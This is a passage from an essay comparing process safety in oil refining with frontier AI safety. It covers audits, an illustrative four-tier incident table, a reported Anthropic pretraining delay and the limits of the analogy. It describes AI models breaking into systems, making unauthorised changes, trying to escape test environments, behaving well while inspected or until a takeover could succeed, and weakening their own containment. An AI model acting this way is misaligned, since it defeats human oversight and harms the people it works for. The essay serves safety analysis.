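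Independence is hard to achieve at every level. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of a bad result. Brundage and colleagues want auditors' pay not to depend on their findings, and eventually not to come directly from the audited company. Some of Brundage's group work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, and their having some interest in the demand for audits makes the group's warnings about weak audits more persuasive.

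A good audit can reveal a danger, but it doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. BP's executives had several accurate reports about Texas City before the explosion there, so an AI developer would also need to decide in advance who must act on a serious finding and who can stop a release until that person has acted.

### An illustration of four-tier indicators

A developer could adapt the refineries' four tiers to count its own failures. The tiers below are an illustration, and no developer or standards body has adopted them.

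| Tier | What the developer would count | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious harm or loss of control | A death, or a model breaking into another organisation's systems |
| 2 | Lesser harm or loss of control | A model changes a company system without permission and staff reverse the change |
| 3 | Demands on safeguards, and failures in tests | A blocked attempt to leave a test environment, or a planted violation that monitoring misses |
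| 4 | How well people carry out safety routines | Share of agent activity monitored, time from alert to response, code changes per reviewer, age of permission exceptions, overdue actions from investigations |

Most of the Tier 4 examples come from Carlucci and colleagues, who suggest publishing summary figures and giving the details only to an auditor, because the details could help an attacker. The developer would report Tiers 1 to 3 per million agent tasks, much as refineries adjust for hours worked.

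The Tier 1 count would usually be zero, so it would reveal little. Tier 3 would be more useful. If staff planted 300 violations and the monitoring caught them all, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1 in 100 on its miss rate for violations of that kind. A rise in blocked attempts would be harder to interpret because, like the rising count of leaks at Texas City, it could mean that the problem was growing or that staff were getting better at noticing it.

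### A delay with no incident behind it

AI developers can take safety measures before a disaster like Texas City, Longford or Macondo, not only after people have died. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first main stage of building it) by at least six weeks. It wanted to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

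Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model after deciding that the next generation required a higher standard than it could then meet. Amodei wrote that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to other work, including alignment projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

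At Texas City, supervisors started the unit and put off repairing the faulty transmitter, whereas Anthropic postponed its own start to make time for repairs. The summer's incidents may have made the delay easier to accept inside the company, but Anthropic did not wait for another incident before acting.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a delay that sets one company back can still barely postpone the arrival of dangerous AI, because competitors can carry on. In that case, Anthropic's delay would be valuable mainly for the repairs.

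It was also a voluntary decision by one company. After the summer pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI developers have no established theory of how models fail, so an AI safety case must rely heavily on tests. A model's result on one wording of a test may reveal little about its result on another. A well-organised safety case with weak evidence could be worse than none, because people might trust it.

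AI developers also have no accident rates for catastrophes. Carlucci and colleagues rejected numerical modelling of loss of control because there was no agreed way to divide such an event into steps, no past catastrophe to count and no mature measure of models' tendencies. Layer of protection analysis would still need failure rates for independent barriers, and an AI model that monitors another may not be an independent barrier if both had similar training, because they may miss the same things.

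AI models also change faster than plant equipment. Years of tests on one relief valve are useful because next year's valve will be the same. Google's STPA pilot took five months, and a developer might replace its model before analysts finished a similar study.

Unlike a valve, a model might behave better when it is being inspected. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in December 2025, approaches this problem through the difference between evident and hidden failures. Operators notice an evident failure, such as a large leak, during normal work. They may not notice a hidden one, such as a valve stuck open, until they urgently need to close the valve. The engineer, who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil, warns that training a model to pass tests for bad behaviour can turn evident failures into hidden ones. If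 a developer did this, its Tier 3 count could fall while the danger grew.

AI developers may also not get a survivable first accident to learn from. Brundage and colleagues observe that many industries accepted strict outside checks only after a disaster. The United States, for example, began to require approval of new drugs after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. If an AI system permanently took control away from people, nobody could hold an inquiry and change the rules. Near misses might not warn developers either, because a system able to take control might also be able to behave well until it was likely to succeed.

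The engineer concludes that a mature industry facing such a risk would stop. The engineer roughly estimates that the oil and gas industry routinely accepts, at most, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from a single source. In a 2023 survey, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. The engineer admits that the comparison is imperfect, since the survey covers the whole field instead of one project in one year. The survey also records opinions, not measurements. Even if the lower figure were a thousand times too high, the chance of killing everyone would still be 1 in 20,000. The engineer knew of no major developer that had published an estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards.

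### Did process safety begin with data?

One reply to these objections is that process safety also began without much data. A hazard and operability study, for example, needs no record of past accidents. Mylius argues that expert judgment may suit AI better than calculation because numerical methods can fail when there is no precedent.

This deals well with the lack of accident rates, but not with the lack of a theory. MIRI's reviewer notes that some scientists on the Manhattan Project feared a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody had exploded one, but the scientists understood the physics well enough to calculate the risk. Early process engineers could likewise draw on chemistry and thermodynamics before they had accident statistics, but AI developers have no comparable theory.

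A developer needs the missing theory to prove that a model is safe or to calculate the chance of a disaster, but not to decide who can pause a model or to investigate a blocked attempt. The speed of change is less of a problem for STPA than it first appears, because much of its diagram describes the company around the model, and Mylius expects analysts to be able to reuse many parts of it.

The least affected safeguards are those that do not rely on the model's good behaviour, such as denying the gas plant's model any access to the safety controls. Such safeguards are harder to arrange for a coding agent, which has to change code to be useful. Carlucci and colleagues are particularly concerned about agents that can alter the systems a developer uses to train and test its models, because these agents could weaken the safeguards meant to contain them.
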